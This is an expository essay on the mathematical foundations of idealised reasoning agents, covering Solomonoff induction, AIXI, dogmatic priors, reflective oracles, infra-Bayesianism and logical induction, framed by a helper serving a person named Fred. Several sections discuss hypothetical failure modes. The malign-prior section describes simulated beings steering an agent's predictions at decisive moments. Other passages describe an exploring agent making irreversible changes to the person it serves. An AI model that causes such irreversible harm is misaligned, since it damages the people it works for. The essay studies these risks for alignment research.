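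If chance plays a part, even a perfect predictor gets some bits wrong, so we have to compare the agent's probabilities with the true ones. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, gives the bound for this case:

total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

For a 1,000-bit hypothesis, this comes to about 693. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a version that counts only the error in the probability of a 0, which halves the figure to about 347. Each step where that probability is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the agent should expect at most about 34,700 steps with an error that large. Yudkowsky's robot receives 66 million bits in each webcam frame, so 34,700 bits is about one two-thousandth of a frame.

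Solomonoff published the first bound of this kind fourteen years after he proposed the prior. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls it the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity. Hutter also argues that no other reasonable prior gives a much better bound.

The bound limits the total error, but not when the errors happen or how much harm they do. An agent can correctly predict a billion bits about the weather and then make one of its 1,000 mistakes about whether Fred would consent to an irreversible operation on his brain.

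### How much the choice of machine matters

The length of a hypothesis depends on which universal computer U runs it as a program. Suppose hypotheses A and B both take 500 bits to describe on U, so the agent starts with even odds. A second computer has a built-in command that shortens B to 400 bits but leaves A at 500. An agent that uses this computer starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of B, or about 10³⁰ to 1.

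Now suppose that A is true and predicts every observation with certainty, while B gives each one a probability of 1/2. Each observation then doubles the odds in favour of A, so it carries one bit of evidence. After 100 observations the two hypotheses are equally probable, and after 110 A is about a thousand times as probable as B. So about 100 bits of evidence offset a 100-bit difference between machines.

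For prediction, then, the choice of machine is usually a small problem. Switching machines changes the length of every hypothesis by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. Hutter considers 100 a reasonable size for this constant and would accept up to 2³⁰, but not 2⁵⁰⁰. The robot's webcam delivers 2³⁰ bits in about a quarter of a second, although few of them will be relevant to any particular question.

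The agent gets no evidence on some questions. Suppose two models of Fred, A and B, make the same predictions about everything he will do this year but different predictions about what he would want after thirty years of study. Watching him for a year leaves the agent's odds between A and B unchanged. If the choice of machine favoured B by 100 bits, the agent is still almost certain that B is right.

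Markus Müller tried to solve this in 2010 by finding the most natural universal machine. He looked at how easily universal machines simulate one another and searched for a stable set of weights for them. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that no such set of weights exists. Requiring a short translation to and from some reference machine would still leave somebody to choose the reference machine.

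### Good predictions and bad actions

The choice of machine can matter a great deal for AIXI, which has to act as well as predict. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow almost any rule of behaviour by assigning a high probability to punishment for breaking it.

The construction starts with any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever". Next, it defines a special environment that behaves just as the ordinary universal prior predicts for as long as the agent keeps to the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The dogmatic prior combines the two:

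dogmatic prior = 1/2 × (special environment) + ε/2 × (ordinary universal prior)

The mixture still gives every computable environment some weight, so it still counts as a universal prior. As long as the agent keeps to the policy, both parts of the mixture make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weight. If ε is 0.01, the special environment keeps about 99 per cent of the total weight throughout.

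Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.02 and the right lever would give 1. The agent expects at most about 0.0099 from pulling the right lever, because it is 99 per cent sure that doing so leads to hell. So it pulls the left lever forever. It expects 0.02 each time and receives it, so its predictions are excellent. The error bound holds, but the agent never learns what the right lever does because it never pulls it.

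The machine behind this prior can be fairly similar to an ordinary one. For ε = 0.01, a program written for the ordinary machine needs only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. This 7-bit bias stops the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it, so the agent never overcomes it, even though 100 bits of evidence were enough to overcome a 100-bit bias in the earlier example.

In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the favoured policy gets every third bit right, the agent follows it and does worse than random guessing. The agent may know the next bit and still give the wrong answer because it expects deviating from the policy to lead to hell. AIXI does succeed at this task if it considers only the next reward, because the prospect of hell afterwards then doesn't affect its choice.

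These results also undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Suppose the machine used to measure intelligence puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on a world where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to perfect reward forever. AIXI would then score at most 0.001, and any policy with a different first move would score at least 0.999. On a suitable machine, even doing nothing gets very close to the top score. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one, but Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy, because for each one there is some environment that rewards it and punishes its rivals.

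Leike and Hutter say that we should regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and nobody has shown that an ordinary programming language would produce a dogmatic agent. But they also point out that changing the weights can give a dogmatic prior to any Bayesian agent with hypotheses about how the world responds to it, even if its set of hypotheses is much smaller than AIXI's. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to sets of environments that do not contain the universal mixture itself. So universality alone can't justify trusting the agent's actions, and we also need a reason to trust its initial weights.

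More exploration would help. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds deliberate exploration to Bayesian planning, and its average performance over time approaches the best available, whatever machine defines the prior. But it sometimes has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because an agent that can no longer do anything useful is trivially doing the best it can. A helper that learned about Fred's values this way might make a few irreversible changes to him to find out whether he objects.

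### What approximations lose

No real agent can compute the universal prior, so designers would have to use an approximation. One approach is to train a neural network to predict the output of many randomly chosen programs. If training fully minimises the network's average log loss, the network makes the same predictions as a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution the programs were drawn from. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) works out what happens when training falls slightly short of that minimum.

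The network's shortfall, η, is its average extra surprise, in bits, compared with the ideal predictor. Averaged over worlds according to the prior, the extra prediction error is also of order η, but in a single world of complexity K it can be of order η × 2^K. Li and Teng prove that this worst case occurs for infinitely many worlds.

Their proof damages the ideal predictor in a way that rarely matters. For example, a 20-bit program might describe a world whose first observations have a one-in-a-million chance according to the ideal predictor. The damaged predictor is identical except that, after exactly those observations, it guesses the next 1,000 bits by flipping a coin. On average this adds at most 1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.001 bits to its loss, because the damage matters in only one world in a million. But in the 20-bit world it adds 500 to the total squared error, while the ideal predictor's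 total would be at most about 14. A designer who tested the two predictors on typical worlds would hardly see a difference.

How much this matters depends on how rare the important cases are. If no kind of world is more than C times as common in use as in training, Li and Teng show the total error is at most of order log C + C × η. With η = 0.001 and C = 1,000, these terms are about 10 and 1, which is tolerable. If C is a billion, the second term is a million. They suggest adding training data for rare but important tasks, and they think their results help explain why language models can do well on benchmarks but badly in unusual situations.

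A value-extrapolating agent would have to predict the values of people who had studied for thirty years longer than anyone has, or of a humanity that had grown up together for centuries more. Such cases are rare or absent in any data designers could collect, so good average performance is weak evidence that the agent would predict them correctly. Extra training data would help only if somebody already knew the right predictions.

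### An agent that stands outside the world

AIXI treats the agent and its environment as two separate programs that exchange messages. Nothing in the environment can rewrite the agent's program. People usually compare the agent to a video game player, who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't think the game is running her brain. Rob Bensinger, a contributor to LessWrong, called this view *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, after René Descartes, who thought the mind was separate from the body.

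A real robot's memory and processor are objects in the world. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) describes a robot that lifts an anvil above its own head. The robot could point a sensor at its memory cells and learn to predict the readings, including what they would show after a blow. But none of its hypotheses connects those cells with its future choices, so it stays confident that damage to its body will never corrupt its memories.

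Xia, a character in the dialogue, proposes fixing this with rewards. The designers could lower the robot's reward as it lifts the anvil and raise it as the robot moves away from a volcano. This might work for anvils and volcanoes, but the designers would have to foresee each danger. The robot also learns only that anvils are unpleasant, so it would have no reason to avoid a new kind of damage that came without warning.

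No learner knows that anvils are dangerous before it has evidence about them, and AIXI can learn a lot from experience. One commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places. Whenever somebody destroys a machine, the agent finds that it can no longer see or act in that place, and from this it could work out what would happen if it lost all of them. The commenter conceded that the agent might still behave irrationally about other changes to itself, such as cutting the cables between its machines.

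Death may be the easier case. As Leike and Hutter mention, AIXI's hypotheses can give some probability to the observations stopping, which can be read as the agent's death. But AIXI cannot represent surviving with an altered mind. Suppose somebody edits the helper's memory so that it remembers Fred refusing box B. A sensible helper that knew this might happen would keep a backup or ask Fred again. AIXI plans as if its later choices will depend on what it really observed, so it would see no point in either precaution.

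Dai replied in the comments on *Solomonoff Cartesianism* that updateless decision theory may already solve the problem. His argument starts from the fact that mathematical truths have physical consequences. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, so we can predict that no physical computer will ever find one. The output of a decision algorithm is also a mathematical fact, with consequences for every physical object that runs the algorithm.

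On this approach, the agent considers whole worlds, some of which contain a robot running its algorithm. It works out what would happen in those worlds if the algorithm's output were "drop the anvil". In a world with ordinary physics, the anvil breaks the robot. The robot is already part of the world the agent is considering, so the agent doesn't need a special hypothesis about where its mind is.

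Dai's answer removes the boundary between agent and world, but unlike AIXI, it needs a theory of logical uncertainty and a utility function that ranks whole worlds. It needs the theory because the agent has to reason about the consequences of its output before it knows what that output is. It needs the utility function because a reward signal arrives only at the robot, and the robot may be broken.

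### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

A more direct repair keeps the universal prior and applies it to the agent's actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. People had generally assumed that it would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before.

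AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers, so none of its hypotheses could generate AIXI's actions, and the realizability assumption fails. Wyeth and Hutter could prove little about what actions such an agent would take, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

The example uses a very simple environment. The agent outputs a 0 or a 1, and the environment sends the same bit back as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the joint predictor never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match the action, though a person would notice the pattern within a few rounds. The total probability that the joint predictor gives to the correct rewards shrinks towards zero, whereas under AIXI's ordinary prior that probability always stays above some fixed positive amount.

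A small change removes this failure for computable environments without randomness. The universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the joint predictor eventually learns any such environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the same is true of environments that involve chance. They also point out that a real joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce the bad sequences, so nobody knows how it would behave in practice.

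Researchers at MIRI had earlier found a more thorough solution, in which the agent's hypotheses are programs that can query a "reflective oracle". The oracle reports whether a given program, which may itself query the oracle, has a probability greater than p of outputting 1. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle can answer at random, which prevents contradictions when programs query it about themselves. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

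With this oracle, an AIXI-like agent is no harder to compute than its own hypotheses, so its actions need not come from an imaginary adversary. A halting oracle, by contrast, left the agent's actual world outside its prior. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version and add that a program can approximate a suitable oracle increasingly well over time. The version's serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computation, so it isn't clear what the theory implies about an agent that improves its own code.

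*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) goes further and has the agent predict its own actions. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a single program, called a universe, that produces both the actions and the observations. Hutter co-authored this paper and the two that criticise AIXI.

Choosing a set of hypotheses is harder when agents have to predict each other. Suppose agent 1's hypotheses don't include agent 2's true policy. If we add it, agent 1's beliefs change, and it may choose a new policy that agent 2's hypotheses don't include. If we add that policy to agent 2's hypotheses, agent 2 may change its policy too, and so on without end. The solution is a set of hypotheses that already contains the policies of the agents that reason with it.

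Meulemans and colleagues build such a set with a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictions, such as whether the predictor gives the next bit more than a 70 per cent chance of being 1. The predictor is a weighted average over programs that can consult the oracle, so the predictor and the oracle depend on each other. The main theorem shows that a consistent pair exists. Agents that share this predictor can learn to predict themselves and each other accurately, and each can treat its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do.

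The new oracle is closer to Solomonoff induction than the reflective oracle, which can assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish. But unlike the reflective oracle, it requires all the agents to share one prior and limits how many steps ahead each can plan.

Neither oracle solves the problem of dogmatic priors. An agent that understands that it has a body can still refuse to try the other lever because it believes that doing so would lead to hell. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any set of fixed policies, however foolish, there are beliefs under which every agent thinks its own policy is best and never sees evidence against this. They conclude that agents would need to explore more actively to correct such beliefs, and leave this for future work.

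### Hypotheses with aims of their own

Christiano argued in 2016 that some programs in the universal prior might simulate agents who deliberately mislead whoever uses it. Mark Xu later set out the argument step by step in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

The universal prior includes programs that simulate universes, and some of these programs are very short. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few simple rules, takes few bits to specify but can produce complicated behaviour. Some simulated universes probably contain intelligent beings with preferences. These beings might work out that somebody elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions.

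A program in the prior has to output a string, so a program that simulates a universe must also specify which part of that universe to read as the output. The beings could take control of a part that is easy to specify and write a string there that matches everything our agent's camera has recorded, until an important decision comes up and they change it. The program that simulates them would then be one of our agent's hypotheses, and it would have predicted every observation correctly up to that decision.

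Suppose the honest hypothesis needs 100 bits for our laws of physics and 300 bits to pick out this camera. The beings' program needs 100 bits for its own laws and 250 bits to pick out the place where they write. It is 50 bits shorter, so it has about 10¹⁵ times the weight. Both hypotheses have predicted everything correctly so far, so the evidence hasn't changed these odds, and the agent would follow the beings' prediction at the decisive moment.

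These numbers are invented, but the beings may have the advantage. The honest hypothesis has to specify the camera wherever it is, while the beings can choose the most convenient place in their universe. They can also concentrate on cases where a prediction matters.

All of this is consistent with the error bound. If the beings give the true next bit a probability of zero, their hypothesis loses all its weight as soon as the agent sees that bit. But the bound allows the agent up to 400 mistakes in a 400-bit world, and the beings would try to choose which ones it makes. False predictions that nobody checks would serve them even better. If the agent asks what Fred would want after thirty years of study, and Fred never does the studying, no later observation can expose a false answer.

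One reply is that this isn't an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes the reasoning that if the universal prior is the right way to form beliefs, and it implies that we are probably in a simulation whose controllers will interfere, then we should expect them to interfere. The post then reports a partial change of mind. This reply depends on the universal prior being right, and the choice of machine already casts doubt on that. A gap of 50 bits between two hypotheses could easily come from the choice of machine rather than from anything about the world.

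*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different difficulty. No program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't compute it or simulate anyone who does. It is hard to see how they could search for universes in which somebody uses it. In the comments, a defender of the argument replied that the beings don't need to run the prior, only a more efficient way to work out roughly what it would predict, and that most problems have both slow and fast solutions. This reply has some support, since people reason about the universal prior without being able to compute it. But knowing its general properties is much easier than controlling its predictions about a particular camera.

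Other critics doubt that the beings could find the right place to write. The beings don't know which part of their universe a given program reads as its output, so most of their attempts would miss. Christiano replies that they can miss most of the time, because very few of the programs that simulate our own universe read their output from this particular camera, and the beings only need a higher success rate than that. But different groups of beings would want different predictions, and it isn't clear what would happen when they competed.

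The disagreement is mostly about how many bits each kind of hypothesis needs. Nobody has calculated this, and the prior is uncomputable, so it can't be run to find out. For a computable approximation, the answer would depend on which programs its search can find and whether it penalises long running times, which would count against programs that predict a webcam's output by simulating a universe for billions of years.

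## Does Bayesian updating still work when every hypothesis is wrong, or when the question is mathematical?

The error bound for Solomonoff induction and Bayesian updating in general both depend on realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers. If it isn't, more evidence may not help at all.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches someone flip a fair coin, but considers only two hypotheses: that the chance of heads is 1/3, and that it is 2/3. It starts with even odds. Heads is twice as probable if the chance is 2/3, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3. Each tail halves them. At any point, then,

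odds of 2/3 against 1/3 = 2^(heads − tails)

In 100 flips of a fair coin, the gap between heads and tails is typically about 10, the square root of 100. With 55 heads and 45 tails, the agent favours a false hypothesis by odds of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. After 10,000 flips, a typical gap is 100 and the odds are about 10³⁰ to 1. The gap also keeps crossing zero, so the agent never stops switching between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

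These beliefs cost the agent money. Suppose a dealer sells tickets for 60 cents that pay a dollar if the next flip is heads, and similar tickets for tails. Whenever heads are ahead by three or more, the agent gives heads a probability of at least 0.63 and buys a heads ticket. The ticket is worth 50 cents, so the agent loses 10 cents on average. When tails are ahead by three or more, it loses just as much on tails tickets. Its losses never lead it to suspect that the coin is fair, because it can treat them only as evidence for one wrong hypothesis over the other.

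If we add the hypothesis that the coin is fair, a prior of 1 per cent is enough, as it was for Fred's pocket, to make the agent stop buying tickets after 1,000 flips with 516 heads. Those results are about 2⁶⁹ times as probable with a fair coin as with a 2/3 chance of heads, and about 2¹⁰¹ times as probable as with a 1/3 chance.

The example is unusually bad because the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. An agent that considered chances of 0.4 and 0.9 would settle on 0.4, and its predictions would be off by only 0.1. But this works because the coin never changes. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that one can sometimes prove guarantees for a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all wrong if the environment is *ergodic*, which roughly means that it settles into a stable pattern of probabilities. She considers this a very strong assumption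 that fails in realistic cases. It would probably fail for a person whose opinions change over thirty years of study.

### Why a real agent is in this position

The universal prior avoids the problem in any computable world by including every program. A real agent can't do this because it has to calculate with each hypothesis it uses, so each one must take less computation than the agent does. An exact model of the world would take more computation than the agent, since the world contains the agent, Fred and everything else. As Kosoy puts it, the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". A faster computer doesn't help, because the world the agent has to model then includes that computer.

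An ordinary Bayesian agent can use only computationally simple hypotheses, so it is certain that the world is computationally simple, which is false. Kosoy calls this certainty a dogmatic belief.

Other agents cause the same problem even if the rest of the world is simple. Suppose Fred and his neighbour each have a helper that needs to predict what the other helper will do. If Fred's helper is much more powerful, it can include an exact model of the neighbour's helper among its hypotheses, but if the two are equally powerful, they usually can't both do this.

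### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists met this difficulty before AI researchers did. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeat the same game approach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could gain much by changing strategy alone, if two conditions hold. Each player must give some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others are actually using, and must always do what is best given its beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best strategies of players who take that set as their hypotheses.

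*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set of strategies that works. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect alone. The set contains all strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", along with the strategy of never defecting first. A player who considers only these will cooperate until it thinks the other is about to defect, and then defect forever, which is itself a strategy in the set. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set.

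Their general solution is the set of all policies that a program can carry out with the help of a reflective oracle. As the previous section explained, this oracle reports whether a program's chance of outputting 1 is above a given number, and may answer at random when the two are exactly equal. The set contains every ordinary computable policy. To show that it also contains the best responses, Leike and colleagues first prove that a program with the oracle can compute the agent's overall prediction, the weighted average of all its hypotheses. They then have to show that such a program can pick the better of two actions, α and β. Let V(α) and V(β) be the expected rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and write a program that outputs 1 with probability

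(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

This probability is above 1/2 exactly when α is better. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.5, it is 0.6, so the oracle has to answer yes and the agent takes α. The oracle can answer at random only if the two actions are equally good, and then it doesn't matter which one the agent takes.

The main drawback is that no program can compute such an oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that one of these oracles is *limit computable*, so a program can keep improving its guess at each answer and will get as close as we like, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. They describe their solution as purely theoretical.

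A grain of truth also isn't enough if the players don't know what game they are in. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues give both players dogmatic priors, under which each expects zero reward forever if it departs from a fixed routine. The first player repeats α, α, β and the second always plays α. The first could win every round by always playing α, and the second could do so by playing the opposite of the first's routine. Neither ever departs from its routine, although each has the other's policy among its hypotheses.

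Thompson sampling solves this. An agent that uses it picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, they approach an equilibrium in any computable game, known or unknown. But they do so by trying things out, which carries the same dangers as it does for BayesExp.

Kosoy calls reflective oracles fragile, because the agents have to agree in advance on the oracle and the kind of prior. Leike and colleagues' result allows the agents to have different priors, but they must still share an oracle. Two companies that built helpers separately would have to arrange for the helpers to share one. Fred poses less of a problem, because if an ordinary program can simulate him, his policy is in the set whichever oracle the helper uses.

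An extended version of the result, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), drops the restriction to binary symbols. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which answers a question other researchers raised in 2023. Meulemans and colleagues did something similar in 2025 with a different oracle. Both results extend what an ideal agent can represent, but neither makes the agent small enough to build.

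### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy and Alex Appel took a different approach, which they call infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

Formally, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For one flip of a coin, it might be every chance of heads from 0.3 to 0.45. For an endless string of bits, it might be every distribution on which all the even-numbered bits are 0. The odd-numbered bits can then be anything, even something that no program could compute. (The sets must be convex, meaning that any average of two members is also a member.)

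AXRP host Daniel Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy replied that the average would be a single distribution, so an agent using it would make definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits. If those bits are too complex for the agent to model, its predictions may be wrong, and it would be in the same position as the agent with the coin.

The agent still has a prior over its hypotheses, but it judges each policy by the worst case within each set:

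value of a policy = Σ (prior of the set) × (lowest expected utility on any distribution in the set)

It then chooses the policy with the highest value. Suppose its only hypothesis about the coin is that the chance of heads is always between 1/3 and 2/3. In the worst case, a heads ticket is worth 33 cents, and so is a tails ticket. The agent refuses to pay 60 cents for either, so the dealer can no longer take its money. But it would also refuse a ticket at 40 cents, even though the ticket is worth 50 cents if the coin is fair.

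In the example of Fred's boxes, the helper's choice depends on which possibilities go into the same set. Suppose the helper's only hypothesis is that the diamond is in box A or box B. Handing over either box is worth 0 in the worst case, while opening both and letting Fred look is worth 0.98, so the helper opens both. If the same set also includes the possibility that the diamond is in Fred's pocket, opening both boxes is worth −0.02 in the worst case, because Fred goes to the small trouble of looking and finds nothing. Handing over a box is still worth 0, so the helper hands one over without letting Fred look. If the pocket is instead a separate hypothesis with a prior of 0.01, opening both boxes is worth about 0.97, and the helper sensibly opens them. So designers would have to choose the sets as carefully as they choose a prior.

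In return, the agent needs only a true partial description of the world to get a guarantee. If the true world is in one of the sets in its prior, the agent can learn this and in time do about as well as a policy designed for the worst case in that set. How useful this guarantee is depends on how much the description rules out. A set that contains every possible distribution is always correct, but the agent can't be sure of achieving anything in it. At the time of the interview, Kosoy and Appel had worked out how fast the agent learns, but only for some toy settings.

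Updating is also harder with sets. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins a dollar. Otherwise, the agent must bet on red or black, and wins a dollar if it guesses correctly. Before the draw, a plan to bet on black has a 60/90 chance of winning whatever the mix, because it wins if the ball is black or yellow. A plan to bet on red could have a chance as low as 30/90, so the agent plans to bet on black.

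Now it learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates each distribution separately, the worst case for black is that the urn has no black balls, so a bet on black can't win. The worst case for red is still a 30/90 chance of winning. So the agent bets on red and abandons its plan, although nothing unexpected has happened.

Kosoy and Appel fix this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. The first is how probable the agent's current situation was initially, and the second is the utility the agent expected in the situations that didn't occur. An urn with no black balls has 60 yellow ones, so the agent already had a good chance of winning there. When it takes that chance into account, it bets on black as planned. The agent then always follows the policy it judged best at the start, as updateless decision theory requires.

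### Uncertainty about what follows

Even an agent with the true hypothesis may not know what the hypothesis implies. The usual theory of probability doesn't allow for this. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. So a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. The same argument gives every theorem a probability of 1, including those nobody has proved yet.

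Soares and Fallenstein illustrate a gap in Bayesian theory with a box that contains a complicated machine. Someone drops a ball in at the top, and it comes out of one of two chutes. In the theory, a Bayesian can be uncertain which machine is in the box, but once it knows the machine, it also knows which chute the ball will come out of. A real reasoner could have the full plans and still not know, because working through them takes too long. This is logical uncertainty, and more thinking can reduce it without new observations.

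Mathematicians deal with uncertainty about mathematical statements all the time. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs differ by only 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) say Zhang's proof tempted them to put more trust in the conjecture. They couldn't use Bayes' rule to work out how much more.

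It is hard to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before a proof is available. Designing a reasoner that is eventually right about every theorem is easy, because it could give each statement a probability of 0 until a proof turns up and then switch to 1. But that reasoner doesn't help someone who needs the answer before the proof.

### A market in theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents means that the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 0.75. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and the reasoner publishes new prices at which it must buy and sell shares.

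The traders are computer programs that read the prices and place orders. Each trader's running time may grow from day to day, but no faster than some polynomial, such as n³ on day n. A reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a logical inductor, if no such trader can make unlimited profits while its possible losses stay limited.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked about $5. The trader then makes 50 cents a day forever, so the reasoner fails the criterion.

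A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose that "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is provable alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. It has paid $5 for shares worth at least $10, because at least one of the two statements must be true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only on proof, traders would be betting on what is provable. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that is consistent with what the prover has shown so far. This eventually forces the prices of a statement and its negation to add up to $1, even if neither has a proof.

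The criterion weakens a requirement from an older argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no *efficient* strategy can find endless bets of this kind. Their criterion provides an independent check for logical uncertainty, as Shannon's limit does for surprise.

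They also prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. The program works through a list of all the efficient traders and brings in one more each day. It caps each trader's losses with a budget and combines them into one large trader, with less weight for those further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. Over all days together, the large trader's gains come to at most

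1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar

If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the large trader would too, so none of them can.

The program must also price statements about its own prices. Suppose the helper has an exact program for Fred, who will pick box B if the helper's price for "Fred picks box B" is below 50 cents, and box A otherwise. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would leave the program with no stable price to set. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, so that between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. If the helper faces a long series of such choices, its prices settle so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side they are on.

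### What the criterion guarantees, and how soon

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this one criterion, including *provability induction*. If a program can quickly write down an endless list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof is. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general, and the only way to check the thousandth case may be to run the program for a century. The reasoner still learns to expect one of these outputs, because if it kept its prices low, a trader could buy a share, wait for the result, collect the profit and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

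Another property is *self-trust*. Roughly, a logical inductor's probability for a statement, conditional on its later assigning that statement a probability above 0.95, is at least 0.95. It also doesn't expect its probability for a statement to rise or fall on average, because it would already have adjusted for any change it expected.

Logical inductors also avoid the trouble with the coin. Suppose we replace the flips with distant digits of π, which are even about half the time and which no efficient method can predict. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is even" at 67 cents, a trader could sell shares and make about 17 cents on each, so the price must approach 50 cents. The trader only needs to know that the shares are overpriced. As in infra-Bayesianism, correct partial knowledge is useful even without a complete theory.

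But these guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody can say in general how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every theorem and level of confidence, a day after which the price will stay above that level. If one could, we could take any statement and search for a proof while also watching for a price below some level after the day computed for that level. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement never approaches $1. A program could then decide whether any given statement is a theorem, which is impossible.

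We can also replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, and it will still satisfy the criterion. Its users can't make it concentrate on one question. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compare it to Solomonoff induction as an ideal.

### Predicting where a long reflection ends

What Fred would want after thirty years of study is partly an empirical question, because it depends on facts about his brain and his teachers. But even if the helper had all those facts and a program that defined the thirty years exactly, it would still have to work out the program's output, which is a mathematical question. If the program takes too long to run, the helper needs a way to assign probabilities to the possible outputs. Ordinary Bayesianism doesn't provide one, because it assumes that an agent with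 these facts already knows the output.

Logical induction lets the helper start before the program finishes. Statements of the form "after n days of study, the simulated Fred still wants the diamond" are easy to write down but take longer and longer to check as n grows. If they are all true, a logical inductor will come to expect each one well before the simulation gets there. But if Fred changes his mind for good on day 9,000, the inductor's probability for that day's statement could be badly wrong. The logical induction criterion allows any particular mistake, as long as the mistakes don't continue forever. This is a problem for someone who wants to know what Fred should get, because they need the answer to a single question, and the helper may get that one wrong.

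The helper may have to guess. Soares and Fallenstein discuss how an agent can reason about a successor that is smarter than itself. The agent can't work out everything the successor would do, because then it would already be as smart as the successor. The same applies to a Fred whose thirty years of study have made him wiser than the helper. The helper would need general reasons to trust his conclusions, even though it couldn't reproduce them.

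The closest result that logical induction offers is self-trust, a theorem that lets the helper defer to its own future probabilities but not to Fred's later views. The helper will reach its later beliefs by a method that tends to correct its mistakes, while Fred's views might change because of better arguments, or because of boredom or an unusually persuasive teacher.

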